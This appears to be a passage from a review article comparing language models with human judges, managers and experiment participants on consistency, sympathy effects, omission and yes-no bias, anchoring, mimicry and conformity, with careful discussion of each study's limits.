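Correcting for severity requires human scores. Subtracting each model's average offset, estimated from 100 human-marked essays, reduced the typical error from 191 points to 160. Even ten essays brought it down to 167. A correction that also adjusted the spread of the scores reduced it to 154. The remaining error comes from the models ranking the essays differently from the human markers, which shifting or stretching the scale cannot fix. At a pass mark of 600, the harshest of the cheap models wrongly failed 56% of all essays, judged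 by the human scores. After correction with 100 essays, it wrongly failed 10% but now wrongly passed another 16%, so about a quarter of the students still got the wrong result.

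## The same cases given to models and to people

A few studies have given models and people the same cases. Legal scholars reused experiments first run on sitting federal judges, and two economists used ratings of workers. A larger study of hardship stories had no human participants of its own, so its comparison with people is weaker.

### A war crimes appeal

Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, tested whether the law or the defendant has more influence on a judge. They gave 31 US federal judges (32 according to their abstract) 55 minutes each to decide an appeal adapted from a real case at the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. The defendant, a Yugoslav army chief, had supported a Bosnian Serb force that targeted Muslim civilians, and the trial court had convicted him of aiding the force's crimes. The appeal depended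 on whether the prosecution had to prove that he directed his help specifically at those crimes.

Half of the judges received an earlier ruling that such proof was unnecessary, which favoured upholding the conviction. The other half received a ruling that required it, which favoured overturning the conviction. The defendant, who was fictional, was either Ante Horvat, a Croat who regretted the violence and later helped lead a reconciliation commission, or Borislav Vuković, a Serb who ridiculed the tribunal and showed no remorse. A defendant's attitude after the war is irrelevant to the legal question. The two rulings and two defendants made four versions of the case, with about eight judges for each.

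The rate at which judges upheld the conviction differed by 45 percentage points depending on which of the two men was the defendant. The choice of precedent had no detectable effect. The judges' written reasons discussed precedent and policy but did not mention the defendant's character.

With about 16 judges per defendant, the margin of error on that gap is up to 35 points. The true effect of sympathy could therefore be modest or very large, and the experiment could have missed a 30-point effect of precedent. Spamann and Klöhn also describe the precedent as weak, so judges who discounted it were not necessarily ignoring the law.

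In *Judge AI* (2026, first circulated in January 2025), Posner and Saran gave the same appeal to OpenAI's GPT-4o. The precedent strongly affected its decisions and the defendant's character did not, the reverse of the result with judges. Most of the other models they tried gave similar results. GPT-4o behaved most like a group of law students whom Spamann and Klöhn had tested after the judges. The students also gave more weight to precedent and less to sympathy than the judges did.

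Memory of the real case's outcome can't explain GPT-4o's decisions, though the model might have remembered the case from training. The real appeals court overturned the conviction, so a model relying on memory should have overturned it in every version. GPT-4o's decisions instead changed with the precedent.

Posner and Saran also tried to make GPT-4o decide more like a human judge. They asked it to predict how a panel of judges would rule and told it to consider sympathy. It mentioned the sympathetic facts but dismissed them as legally irrelevant. They describe these attempts in *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (Posner and Saran, 2025), a blog post that Claude drafted from their paper and they edited.

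They suggest that the company may have trained the model to respect the rule of law, or that the model may have absorbed the "official story" in which judges only apply the law. The original experiment shows how a model could absorb that story, because the judges left the defendant's character out of their written reasons. Anyone who learned judging from written reasons alone would not discover that character mattered.

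### A car accident in Kansas or Nebraska

Posner and Saran next chose a more ordinary dispute, because few American judges hear war crimes appeals. In the original experiment, reported in *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought* (2024), Klerman and Spamann gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide which state's law applied to a car accident. Beatrice Parker had been badly hurt while her friend Gary Rodgers was driving, and the court had set her pain and suffering damages at $750,000. Kansas caps such damages at $250,000, while Nebraska has no cap.

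The correct answer depends on where the judge sits. Wyoming applies the law of the state where the accident happened. South Dakota applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case, which the researchers intended to be the state where both friends lived. The accident always happened in one state while both friends lived in the other, so judges in Wyoming and South Dakota should always have reached opposite answers:

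| Judge sits in | Accident in Kansas, friends live in Nebraska | Accident in Nebraska, friends live in Kansas |
|---|---|---|
| Wyoming | Kansas law (cap) | Nebraska law (no cap) |
| South Dakota | Nebraska law (no cap) | Kansas law (cap) |

Klerman and Spamann also varied whether Parker or Rodgers was the more sympathetic party, for instance by making one a paramedic and the other a drug dealer. This gave eight versions, with seven or eight judges for each.

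*Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026) tested GPT-5 on the same cases as human judges. The judges followed the law 52% of the time overall, with a rate of about 77% in Wyoming and less than half in South Dakota. GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro gave the legally correct answer in every run. The only models that did worse than the judges, and only slightly, were older ones that do not reason step by step before answering.

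The judges' answers had a pattern, although their overall score of 52% is close to what guessing would produce. If each state had the same number of judges, 77% in Wyoming and 52% overall imply about 27% in South Dakota. The South Dakota judges would then have chosen the law of the accident's location about 73% of the time, almost as often as the Wyoming judges. The original researchers' summary, which Lutzi (2023) published in a blog post also called *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought*, confirms that judges tended to apply the older location rule even where the newer standard was in force, and reports some bias towards the plaintiff. Much of the gap between the judges' answers and the intended ones therefore came from a shared leaning, which a larger panel would not have removed.

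Wyoming probably offers the fairest comparison, because the rule there leaves little room for interpretation. The gap is 77% against 100%, and with about 30 judges, their 77% has a margin of error of about 15 points. The judges also knew that nobody would appeal their decisions. Klerman and Spamann note that judges may follow the law more closely in real courtrooms, where they face appeals and public scrutiny.

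In the second experiment, which had about twice as many judges as the war crimes experiment and a more typical case, neither the judges nor GPT-5 favoured the more sympathetic party. The large sympathy effect in the war crimes experiment is therefore weak evidence that sympathy generally sways judges, and the second experiment shows no advantage for models in resisting it.

Both experiments also compare repeated runs of one model with single decisions by many people, which makes the model look more consistent. Agreement between GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro is better evidence, but it covers only two models.

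### Formalism and discretion

Legal scholars call the models' approach formalism: applying the rules regardless of the consequences. Legal realists argue that judges are also influenced by policy, morality and their own views. Some realists think this is good, and if they are right, departing from the rule is not always an error.

Posner and Saran begin their case for discretion by comparing judges with law students. Judges have far more experience, yet they follow precedent less closely, so their departures may reflect something they have learned, such as when a strict reading of the rule would be unjust. In a lecture reported in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner asked, "Would you want law students to be judges?" In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran add that judges' departures may help the law develop and keep public support. If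 so, strictly formalist machines could endanger the rule of law.

The war crimes experiment is an awkward example of judicial wisdom. The sympathetic defendant was a Croat and the unsympathetic one a Serb, so nationality may have contributed to the 45-point gap, and few people would defend judges being influenced by nationality. The judges also did not disclose the influence, so neither side could argue against it. Posner's lecture lists as a weakness of AI judges that their stated reasons may not be their real ones, but this experiment suggests that human judges have the same weakness.

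The accident case supports the argument better. A judge who avoids the Kansas cap saves a badly injured woman from losing $500,000, and may have done so out of a sense of justice. South Dakota's standard also leaves room for discretion, since a judge could reasonably think the state where the accident happened has the most significant relationship to it. However, the judges' preference for the older rule looks more like habit than a considered view of fairness. Even when judges have good reasons for departing from a rule, similar litigants get different results if those reasons vary from judge to judge.

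Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, tested how people and models balance legal rules against justice. They ran six experiments with about 50,000 decisions, comparing GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges. People weighed the two against each other. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law, and disregarded legal rules when told to decide by justice. The models also varied much less than the people did.

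The operator can therefore partly choose how formalist a model is. If a court's prompt said "follow the law", the model would apply the rules rigidly, and if it said "decide what is just", the model would disregard them. It would be consistent in either case. Katz and Zamir made the models somewhat less formalist by asking them to consider sympathy or to predict what judges would do, which had not worked for Posner and Saran, but the models remained far more rigid than people.

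### Rating staff with and without objective data

Managers tend to rate their staff leniently, giving far more high ratings than low ones, and they also favour the middle of the scale. In *When Algorithms Rate Performance*, Rilke and Sliwka (2026) tested whether GPT-5-mini does the same, using three studies, each with a clearer standard of performance than the last.

In the first study, the model rated the 2024 performance of the chief executives of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The prompt gave only each person's name and company. On an ordinary five-point scale, the model gave about 60% of them the middle rating, "meets expectations". Rilke and Sliwka then told it to give a 1 to the worst 20% of chief executives, a 2 to the next 20%, and so on. It gave a 1 to one person (0.2%) and a 2 to 3.4%.

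Rating five chief executives in one prompt raised the share of 1s to only 0.8%. The ratings spread out more, but the average went up because the model also gave more top ratings. Rilke and Sliwka think the model learned this leniency from its training texts, since people usually write favourably about business leaders. The study's human comparison comes from published distributions of ratings in other companies. Managers did not rate these chief executives, and it isn't possible to say which of them deserved a 1. But a fifth of any group must be in its bottom fifth, so the model clearly failed to follow the instruction.

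In the second study, GPT-5-mini wrote job applications for three entry-level posts at five randomly assigned levels of quality, and a separate instance of the model rated them without being told the levels. On the ordinary scale it was lenient again, mostly giving the worst applications a 2 or a 3. When it rated five applications at once and was told that each rating should go to a fifth of them, it put roughly 20% in each category. This time, rating in groups lowered the average and made the ratings more accurate. The study had no human raters, and the same model had written the applications, so the differences in quality may have been unusually easy for it to recognise.

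In the third study, Rilke and Sliwka gave GPT-5-mini the same instructions and information as the human supervisors in an earlier experiment by Kusterer and Sliwka. In that experiment, online workers typed out the text in hard-to-read images, with ten images on each of ten pages. Other participants, acting as supervisors, saw a worker's score on one random page and estimated the percentage that the worker got right across all ten pages. They also knew that the average worker got 42.5% right, with a standard deviation of 15.5 points.

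One page is thin evidence. A worker who gets 8 out of 10 may be very good or may have had an easy page, so the best estimate lies somewhere between 80% and the average of 42.5%. Statisticians call an estimate that combines prior knowledge with new evidence in the right proportions Bayesian. Here it is approximately

estimate = w × page score + (1 − w) × average of all workers

w = variance between workers ÷ (variance between workers + variance from luck)

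The variance between workers is 15.5², or about 240. If a worker has the same chance of success on every image, luck adds a variance of about 220 to the score on a ten-image page. The weight w is then 240 ÷ (240 + 220), or 0.52, and the estimate for the worker with 8 out of 10 is 0.52 × 80 + 0.48 × 42.5, which is 62%. This simple calculation ignores the pages' different time limits, which ranged from 17 to 25 seconds. Rilke and Sliwka instead estimated their benchmark by fitting a line that predicts workers' true performance from their page scores.

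GPT-5-mini's ratings were very close to that benchmark. They followed the line 20.2 + 0.525 × page score almost exactly, and this is the formula above with a w of 0.525, since 0.475 × 42.5 is 20.2. The lines that Rilke and Sliwka fitted to the human and machine ratings give these averages:

| Images correct on the page | People, no bonus at stake | People, bonus at stake | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
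| 2 of 10 | 30 | 39 | 31 |
| 4 of 10 | 41 | 51 | 41 |
| 6 of 10 | 53 | 62 | 52 |
| 8 of 10 | 64 | 74 | 62 |

When no bonus was at stake, the people were about right on average, but different supervisors gave very different ratings to workers with the same score. The page score and the bonus together explained only 27% of the variance in human ratings, while almost nothing besides the page score affected the model's ratings. After allowing for how misleading each page was, a single human rating was about 9 points further from the truth than the model's. Averaging several people's ratings would have closed much of that gap.

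Supervisors who knew that the worker would receive $1 plus up to $2 more depending on the rating rated workers 9.7 points higher, which was worth about 19 cents. Averaging the supervisors' ratings would not have removed this effect. GPT-5-mini received the same information and its ratings did not change. This is the clearest case in these studies of a social consideration affecting people's judgements but not a model's. As with the judges, it isn't obviously a mistake, since the supervisors may have wanted a stranger to earn a little more.

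The supervisors were online workers too, with less practice and less at stake than a manager who must face the employee afterwards. A spreadsheet with the formula above would have matched the model. When the model was given the same page scores but asked to use the vaguer, ordinary five-point scale, it still gave 56.5% of workers the middle rating, "meets expectations".

### Hardship stories and a credit score

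Sympathy can also affect decisions about loans, grades and medical care. In *The Paradox of Robustness*, Chun and Elkins (2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5 Mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and several small open ones, on nine cases with explicit rules. In one case, a homeowner with a credit score of 672 wanted to refinance a mortgage. The lender required a score of at least 680, so the correct decision was to refuse.

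The models received this case in three forms. One added a vivid story about the applicant's insecure housing and personal danger. Another added a passage of similar length on something irrelevant, such as a botanical garden, to check that extra text alone had no effect. The third raised the credit score to 700, which should have changed the decision to approval. Without this third form, a model that refused every applicant would look the same as one that judged the case correctly and ignored the story.

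Across more than 14,000 responses, the hardship stories changed the approval rate by −0.1 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.7 to +1.4. The more emotional stories had no more effect than the milder ones. Decisions differed in 2.9% of matched pairs, but almost equally often in each direction, so the differences look like ordinary run-to-run noise.

Chun and Elkins express the effect as Cohen's h, a measure of the difference between two proportions:

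h = 2 arcsin √p₁ − 2 arcsin √p₂

The reported h is 0.003 for the models and 0.3 to 0.8 for people. From an approval rate of 34%, which was about the models' rate in one of the follow-up tests, an h of 0.003 means a rise of about 0.1 percentage points, an h of 0.3 means a rise to 49%, and an h of 0.8 means a rise to 73%.

No people judged these nine cases. The human range comes mainly from reviews of framing experiments, in which people react differently to the same choice described in different words, and of studies in which jurors were influenced by evidence they had been told to disregard. Those tasks leave more room for interpretation than checking whether 672 is below 680. A loan officer given the same rule and the same file might also refuse nearly every time. Chun and Elkins say the most important next step is to study how people judge identical cases.

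Their claim of a roughly hundredfold gap also relies on the exact value of 0.003. The upper end of the confidence interval, 1.4 points, corresponds to an h of about 0.03. Even if the human range applied to these cases, the data would only establish a gap of about tenfold between h and the lower end of that range.

A more basic objection is that the prompt labelled the story inadmissible and told the models to ignore it, so the experiment may only show that models follow instructions. Chun and Elkins tested this by removing those cues in stages:

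| What the models received | Change in approval rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Story called an "applicant statement", no instruction to ignore it | +1.0 points (−2.5 to +4.6) |
| Rules against considering such stories also removed, story placed among the facts of the case | +2.4 points (−1.1 to +5.8) |
| Three new cases with vaguer criteria | +2.3 points (−2.7 to +7.1) |

None of these changes is statistically significant, so the explicit labels were not the main reason for the result. However, the intervals in these smaller tests are wide enough to allow an effect of several points, which would matter to a lender with thousands of applicants. The largest estimate came from one of the vaguer cases, where the decision depended on whether a student had made "substantial progress". A sad story raised the approval rate there by 8.2 points (interval −1.5 to +17.9). One would expect sympathy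 to have an effect in such a case, but the estimate is too uncertain to count as a finding.

The models were also less accurate when the rules needed interpretation. When Chun and Elkins changed the decisive fact, models responded correctly 97–100% of the time in the financial and medical cases, but only 44% and 55% of the time in two grade appeals that depended on the quality of a student's documents.

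Although the models resisted hardship stories, an instruction to approve regardless raised their approval rate from 34% to 85%. Only Claude Haiku 4.5 was essentially unaffected. The experiment used single prompts, so it did not test how models respond to an applicant who keeps pleading over a long conversation. Chun and Elkins also cite evidence that models favour inaction in moral dilemmas more strongly than people do, and that they rate a text differently when told who wrote it.

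### When no rule settles the answer

Models can be just as consistent where the law gives no single answer, but then they may disagree with each other. In *The AI's Philosophy of Contract*, Rizner and Krzus (2025) asked five AI systems whether someone should break a contract when a better deal comes along and the other party can be fully compensated. Lawyers have long argued about this. According to a Vanderbilt Law School post of the same title about the study, GPT-5 recommended breaking the contract 100% of the time and Claude Opus 4.1 did so 3.9% of the time. Each was very consistent, but the advice a client received would depend almost entirely on which model they asked. Telling the models to act as an attorney didn't reduce their disagreement, because it shifted their advice in opposite directions. The study had no human participants, so lawyers might be just as divided.

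Some models give inconsistent answers to the same legal question. Posner and Saran cite an experiment in which Blair-Stanek and Van Durme asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 which side should win a series of invented disputes. Even at temperature zero, some models gave unstable answers to up to half of the questions. Those models are now old, but GPT-4o also applied precedent very reliably in the war crimes appeal, so the same model can look consistent or inconsistent depending on the case.

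A model with low noise may still not make decisions the way people do. Feng, Choudhary and Shrestha used a standard method from behavioural economics, giving people and leading models the same decisions involving risk and trade-offs. Nanyang Technological University's summary, *Why AI Still Makes Unpredictable Decisions*, reports that the models often matched people's accuracy, but people given the same scenario varied widely while the models kept repeating the same choice. A company that used a model to simulate a thousand customers might therefore get the average about right but badly underestimate how much customers differ.

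Small changes in the scenario also changed the models' judgements more than people's. A model could therefore treat two applicants with the same finances unequally if they described their finances differently.

The evidence that models are more consistent than people is therefore strongest when a clear rule or a known distribution determines the answer and the model can check the facts in the material it receives. Ordinary software is also perfectly consistent when it compares 672 with 680, but a language model is more useful in a case like the Kansas accident, where it must extract the relevant facts from briefs and court findings before applying the rule.

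## Tests of cognitive bias taken from psychology

Psychologists write two versions of a problem that differ only in a detail that should not matter, and measure bias as the difference between the answers. This lets them test for bias even in moral dilemmas, which often have no agreed right answer.

*OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which you have hit a deer with your car and it is lying badly injured on the road. You are with a friend who knows how to kill it humanely. In the action version, the friend waits for your word, and you decide whether to have them kill the deer. In the omission version, the friend is about to kill it, and you decide whether to stop them.

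A person who wants to end the deer's suffering should answer "yes" to the first version and "no" to the second, and a person who objects to killing it should do the reverse. Someone who answers "no" both times lets the deer suffer in one version and die in the other. Lee and colleagues call this omission bias, a preference for doing nothing regardless of the outcome. Answering "yes" both times is the opposite fault, action bias.

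With many such pairs, a researcher can compare how often a judge chooses the killing (or whatever the intervention is) when inaction is enough and when it takes action:

gap = rate when inaction is enough − rate when action is needed = share of double "no" − share of double "yes"

The second form follows because a judge who favours the intervention in both versions adds equally to both rates, and one who opposes it in both adds to neither. Random answers produce as many double "yes" pairs as double "no" pairs on average, so they make a judge inconsistent but do not create an average gap.

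### Doing nothing and saying "no"

The main comparison with people is Cheung, Maier and Lieder's *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (2025). Its first study gave 22 dilemmas to 285 people from a representative US sample and to GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1. According to Dolan's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (2025), 13 were moral dilemmas, such as whether to allow medically assisted suicide, and the other nine set self-interest against the common good, such as whether to save water in a drought.

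In the moral dilemmas, the models endorsed inaction more often than people did, whether or not acting meant breaking a moral rule. In the other nine, they were more altruistic than people. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports that, on questions about helping others, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required action. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it meant doing nothing.

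A second study, with 474 people, replicated the omission bias and found a separate preference for the word "no". For example, you might be on an important call when your roommate has a serious problem. One version of the question is whether you leave the call to help, and the other is whether you stay on the call rather than help. The situation and the default are the same in both, so answering "no" twice is a contradiction.

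Cheung and colleagues then repeated the tests with 491 people and everyday dilemmas adapted from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they have behaved badly. Rewording the question changed people's answers by 4.6 points on average, and the four models' answers by 9.8 to 33.7 points. The models did worse than people on the same dilemmas for both biases, though all four models are now more than two years old.

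The preference for "no" is unusual among people. Survey researchers worry more about acquiescence, the tendency to say "yes" or agree. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) tested models for this tendency and found the opposite. When the researchers replaced neutral A/B options in English with "yes" and "no", the number of answers equivalent to "no" rose by 31% to 203%, depending on the model. This happened whether "no" meant agreement or disagreement.

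### Does chatbot training cause these biases?

In their fourth study, Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1. One was trained only to predict text, one was trained further as a chatbot, and one, called Centaur, was trained further on data from psychology experiments. Only the chatbot version showed strong omission and yes–no biases. The likely cause is chatbot training rather than further training in general, since Centaur was also trained further. Maier told Dolan that companies had caused the biases by training models to behave in ways the companies and their users considered good.

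This evidence comes from one family of models. A model trained only to predict text may answer questions erratically, and erratic answers shrink any gap towards zero. The comparison also does not identify which part of chatbot training matters.

*Relative Value Encoding in Large Language Models* describes language models' tendency to choose options that did well compared with the alternatives previously offered alongside them, even when another option pays more. Its preliminary evidence suggests that this bias can appear without any fine-tuning or human feedback.

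### Omission bias in newer models

Lee and colleagues built a larger test. They had GPT-5 rewrite published dilemmas as 657 usable action and omission pairs, and had another model answer each as a follower of five moral philosophies. They kept the 218 pairs on which at least two philosophies consistently favoured opposite outcomes. They tested eight mostly small or older models and then five more:

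| Model | "No" to both | "Yes" to both | Consistent | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 25.2% | 2.3% | 72.5% | 22.9 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 22.0% | 1.8% | 76.2% | 20.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.9% | 0.5% | 81.7% | 17.4 |
| Grok 4.3 | 11.9% | 14.7% | 73.4% | −2.8 |
| GPT-4o | 6.0% | 8.7% | 85.3% | −2.7 |

Grok 4.3 contradicted itself on more than a quarter of the pairs but had almost no gap, because its errors went in both directions. GPT-4o also had almost no gap, although it was one of the four models in Cheung and colleagues' study. The size of the bias therefore depends partly on the dilemmas and their wording.

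These rates describe unusually hard cases. In a random sample of all 657 pairs, the five models' average rate of double "no" answers was 7.5%, compared with 16.6% on the selected pairs. Larger models did better than smaller ones from the same family. For example, Llama 3.1's rate on the selected pairs was 49.1% for the small version and 11.0% for the large one.

No people answered these dilemmas, so we can't tell whether newer models still have a larger omission bias than people. The test also uses "no" for inaction in every dilemma, so a model that merely prefers that word would appear to have omission bias.

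In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) asked ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google whether they approved of or opposed actions in 20 established dilemmas. Huang varied whether the prompt said "yes or no" or "no or yes", to separate a preference for one of the words from a preference for the option listed first or second.

With step-by-step reasoning off, Sonnet 4.5 endorsed a course of action less often when doing so required answering "yes" rather than "no". The gap was 91 percentage points when "yes" was listed first and 49 points when "no" was listed first. The average of the two gaps, 70 points, is the effect of the word, and half the difference between them, 21 points, is the effect of position. These figures are approximate because Huang could not decode all of the model's replies. Turning reasoning on reduced the 91-point gap by about 70 points.

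The newest models in Huang's study did not all prefer "no". Claude Sonnet 5 leaned towards "yes", while Claude Opus 5 had only small biases of any kind at its highest reasoning setting. With reasoning off, GPT-5.6 Luna seemed unbiased in the yes/no test, but when letters replaced the words, it favoured affirming whatever the question proposed, by 0.42 out of a maximum of 1. This effect shrank to between 0.07 and 0.13, too small to distinguish from zero, when Huang rewrote the whole question in Cheung and colleagues' style. Even smaller changes can affect models' moral answers. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) found that relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" changed the answers.

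Neutrality does not seem to explain much of the double "no" to "do you approve?" and "do you oppose?". A neutral person could reasonably give both answers, but when Huang let the models answer in their own words, they committed to a course of action in 97.5% of replies.

### Anchors and nudges

Anchoring is the tendency for estimates to move towards a recently seen number, even an arbitrary one. In an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman, people estimated what percentage of the countries in the United Nations were African. They gave higher estimates after seeing the number 65 than after seeing 10.

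Valencia-Clavijo (2025), in *Anchors in the Machine*, adapted this for six small models. The prompt said that a roulette wheel had landed on a number, then asked whether the true percentage was larger or smaller, and then asked for a best guess. Valencia-Clavijo calculated the probability p(i) that the model gave to each answer i from 0% to 100%, and from these an expected answer:

expected answer = the sum of i × p(i)

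anchoring effect = expected answer after the high number − expected answer after the low number

This method measures small shifts without sampling noise. The effects were mostly in the same direction as people's, but their size varied greatly between models. The models ranged from GPT-2 to Llama 2 7B, all several generations old, and no people took part. The study therefore shows that language models can be anchored, but not whether they are anchored more or less than people, or how current models behave.

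Researchers tested more recent models on nudges, which are changes in how a choice is presented that steer people towards one option. They adapted a game in which players spend points to uncover prizes hidden in baskets and then choose a basket. PsyPost's *AI models are far more susceptible to misleading nudges than humans* reports that misleading nudges influenced the 14 models, including members of the GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 families, much more than they influenced people. The comparison is not perfectly matched, because the original game was visual and the models played it as text. The result still suggests that a model can ignore a hardship story when the rule is clear and be easy to steer when it has to decide what information to buy.

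*Artificial intelligence exhibits human-like cognitive errors in medical reasoning* (Petrova, 2025) describes a study in the journal *NEJM AI* in which models' biases in medical advice were often larger than those of practising doctors.

### Copying people's choices

A model might show a human bias because it has something like the preference that causes the bias in people, or because it copies descriptions of what people do. In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) tried to separate these explanations with two invented currencies, Tenits and Tanas. They told GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 72B that one Tenit was worth exactly one Tana. The models could not have learned a preference between the currencies in training, so any preference had to come from the prompt.

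In the first experiment, the prompt said that people preferred 11 Tenits to 12 Tanas, which implies that they like Tenits better. The model then chose between a guaranteed payment in one currency and a lottery with equal chances of 10 Tenits or 10 Tanas. A guaranteed 10 of either currency is worth exactly as much as the lottery, so a model without a preference has no reason to treat the two currencies differently. The researchers swapped the names in half the sessions, in case a model preferred one name.

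The models favoured the currency that people preferred. When doing so did not reduce the expected winnings, 37.5% of sessions followed people's preference. When the certain payment was only 5, so that taking it halved the expected winnings, 17% of sessions still followed it.

The second experiment reversed the amounts, so that people chose 12 Tenits over 11 Tanas. They would do so even if the currencies were equally valuable, so the choice doesn't show that they prefer Tenits. The models still favoured Tenits about as strongly as before, and in its explanations GPT-4o always took the choice as a sign that people preferred Tenits. Yechiam and Tarabeih conclude that the models copied behaviour without working out what it implied.

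The wording weakens that conclusion, because the prompt still included the statement that people "tend to treat them differently". A reader could reasonably take this to mean that people preferred Tenits and that the examples illustrated that preference. The study had no human participants, who might have made the same inference.

Yechiam and Tarabeih also tested loss aversion, which means giving losses more weight than equal gains. They measured it with a coefficient, λ, which is 1 for someone who weighs the two equally. If a model accepts a coin toss to win $6 or lose $4 but refuses when the loss is $5, its λ lies between 1.2 (6 ÷ 5) and 1.5 (6 ÷ 4). They used the average, 1.35.

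When the prompt described people as loss averse in an invented experiment with 10,583 participants, Qwen's loss aversion (λ) averaged 1.74. When it described people as favouring gains, λ fell to 0.94. GPT-4o's λ changed less, from 1.26 to 1.07. The results were almost the same when the invented experiment had only 43 participants, although a smaller experiment is weaker evidence.

Even a text that criticises a bias can increase it in a language model. Without any text, GPT-4o's loss-aversion coefficient (λ) was 1.09. It rose to 1.79 after GPT-4o read the abstract of a review that reported strong loss aversion in people (a λ of 1.96) and described the behaviour as disproportionate. After an abstract reporting very weak loss aversion, GPT-4o's λ was 1.04. Qwen responded much less, with a λ of 1.17 after the first abstract and 1.05 after the second.

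GPT-4o may have copied the reported choices because the prompt told the models to answer using only the information provided. Still, a user who pastes in a report about biased investors and asks for advice could receive more biased advice, even without expressing an opinion for the model to agree with. Both models in the study are old, and the results do not show whether people would copy the reported choices more or less than the models did.

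### Prompts meant to reduce bias

Lee and colleagues tested four prompts intended to reduce omission bias. These are the averages for their eight main models, which included GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and versions of Llama 3.1:

| Instruction | "No" to both | "Yes" to both | Consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 30.0% | 6.2% | 63.7% |
| Think step by step | 14.0% | 14.3% | 71.7% |
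| State a moral principle first | 20.7% | 11.1% | 68.2% |
| Answer, argue the opposite, answer again | 40.4% | 5.3% | 54.3% |
| Answer, imagine the reversed version, answer again | 56.7% | 1.3% | 42.0% |

To reduce bias, psychologists ask people to argue the opposite, which is similar to asking "could you be wrong?" Here, arguing the opposite made the models less consistent on average. *Legal Decision Biases in GPT* also cites evidence that methods that work for people do not always work for language models.

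Lee and colleagues suggest that when a model answers before reasoning, it uses the reasoning to justify inaction. This fits the averages, since both harmful prompts asked for the answer first. But the prompts also differed in other ways, and stating a principle first raised the small Llama model's rate of double "no" answers from 49.1% to 89.6%. Thinking step by step almost eliminated the average gap, but partly by replacing omission bias with action bias, and more than a quarter of the pairs still had contradictory answers.

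Averaging several estimates reduces bias only if the questions bias the answers in different directions. Repeating one question leaves the bias in place. Suppose a model approves of a plan 20% of the time when asked if it approves, and opposes it 40% of the time when asked if it opposes. The second figure implies 60% support, so the average support is 40%. Any equal and opposite effects of the wording cancel out. Huang found that such averages agreed well with the models' free-text decisions, with a typical correlation of 0.87. Free-text answers would not remove omission bias, however, because the prompt still describes one outcome as the default.

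Making a model compare the amounts can reduce bias in its decisions about money. *Relative Value Encoding in Large Language Models* cites earlier work in which asking models to estimate expected payoffs before choosing almost eliminated the bias. Yechiam and Tarabeih asked GPT-4o about all the lotteries together rather than one at a time. The reported human behaviour then affected its answers only when the possible gain and loss were equal, so that copying people did not reduce the expected payoff.

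### Famous questions and reasonable biases

Many classic experiments are in the models' training data. A model may reproduce the textbook answer to a famous test, which would make it look less biased than it is, or repeat the answers that people gave, which would make it look more biased. This is why Valencia-Clavijo left the African countries question out of the overall results, and why invented currencies are useful.

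Memorisation of training data poorly explains the models' preference for "no". Huang's dilemmas were probably in the training data, but a model repeating a memorised verdict on a story would favour the same outcome however the question was worded. Repeating memorised human answers would not produce a large gap between wordings either, because people showed only a small one. Omission bias is easier to explain as copying from people, since they have it too.

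A second objection is that a bias is not always an error. *Cognitive bias in large language models* argues that many alleged biases in models can be defended in the same ways as people's. One example is anchoring in computer code. A programmer who supplies a partial solution probably included it for a reason, so it may be sensible for a model to stay close to it, whereas there is no such reason to stay close to a number from a roulette wheel.

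Omission bias is less clearly an error than the preference for "no". In the deer example, stopping a friend means interfering with someone else's decision, and many people think that causing a death is worse than allowing one. Someone could therefore answer "no" to both questions for good reasons. Lee and colleagues accept that their measure doesn't show whether acting or refraining is better. The two questions about the roommate differ only in wording, so answering "no" to both has no similar defence.

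Removing a bias also does not guarantee good judgement, as Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026) argue in *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*. A model that chose to kill every injured animal would have no omission gap, even if some could have recovered.

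## Experiments with group pressure and status cues

In experiments published in the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch tested whether people would contradict what they saw to agree with a group. A participant sat in a room with seven to nine other people, who were actors, looked at a line on a card and said aloud which of three other lines had the same length. On some trials the actors all named the same wrong line before the participant answered, and participants gave that wrong answer about 32% of the time. When one actor named the right line, the rate fell to about 5.5%.

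Researchers now run versions of this test on language models, usually by listing other "participants'" answers in the prompt. Other experiments keep the advice or manuscript the same and change only the rank of the adviser or author.

### Asch's experiment as a prompt

In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) asked whether models conform as often as people. They tested 12 openly available models, ranging in size from 3 to 72 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The models answered nine sets of multiple-choice questions. Eight covered science and logical deduction, and one copied Asch's task, with lines drawn as rows of equals signs.

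Each model first answered a question alone. If it was right, it received the question again in a fresh conversation, along with the answers of seven participants who all gave the same wrong letter. The model was then told that it was its turn and that it should reply with only a letter. The conformity rate is the share of these repeated questions on which the model switched to the group's answer.

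The models' average conformity rate was 13.3%, well below the 32% in Asch's study. However, the 32% comes from a different kind of experiment, in which participants spoke aloud in front of other people about something they could see. The models read a list of letters and mostly answered exam questions. On the line task, which is the closest match to Asch's, five of the 12 models, all with 8 billion parameters or fewer, conformed more often than his participants did.

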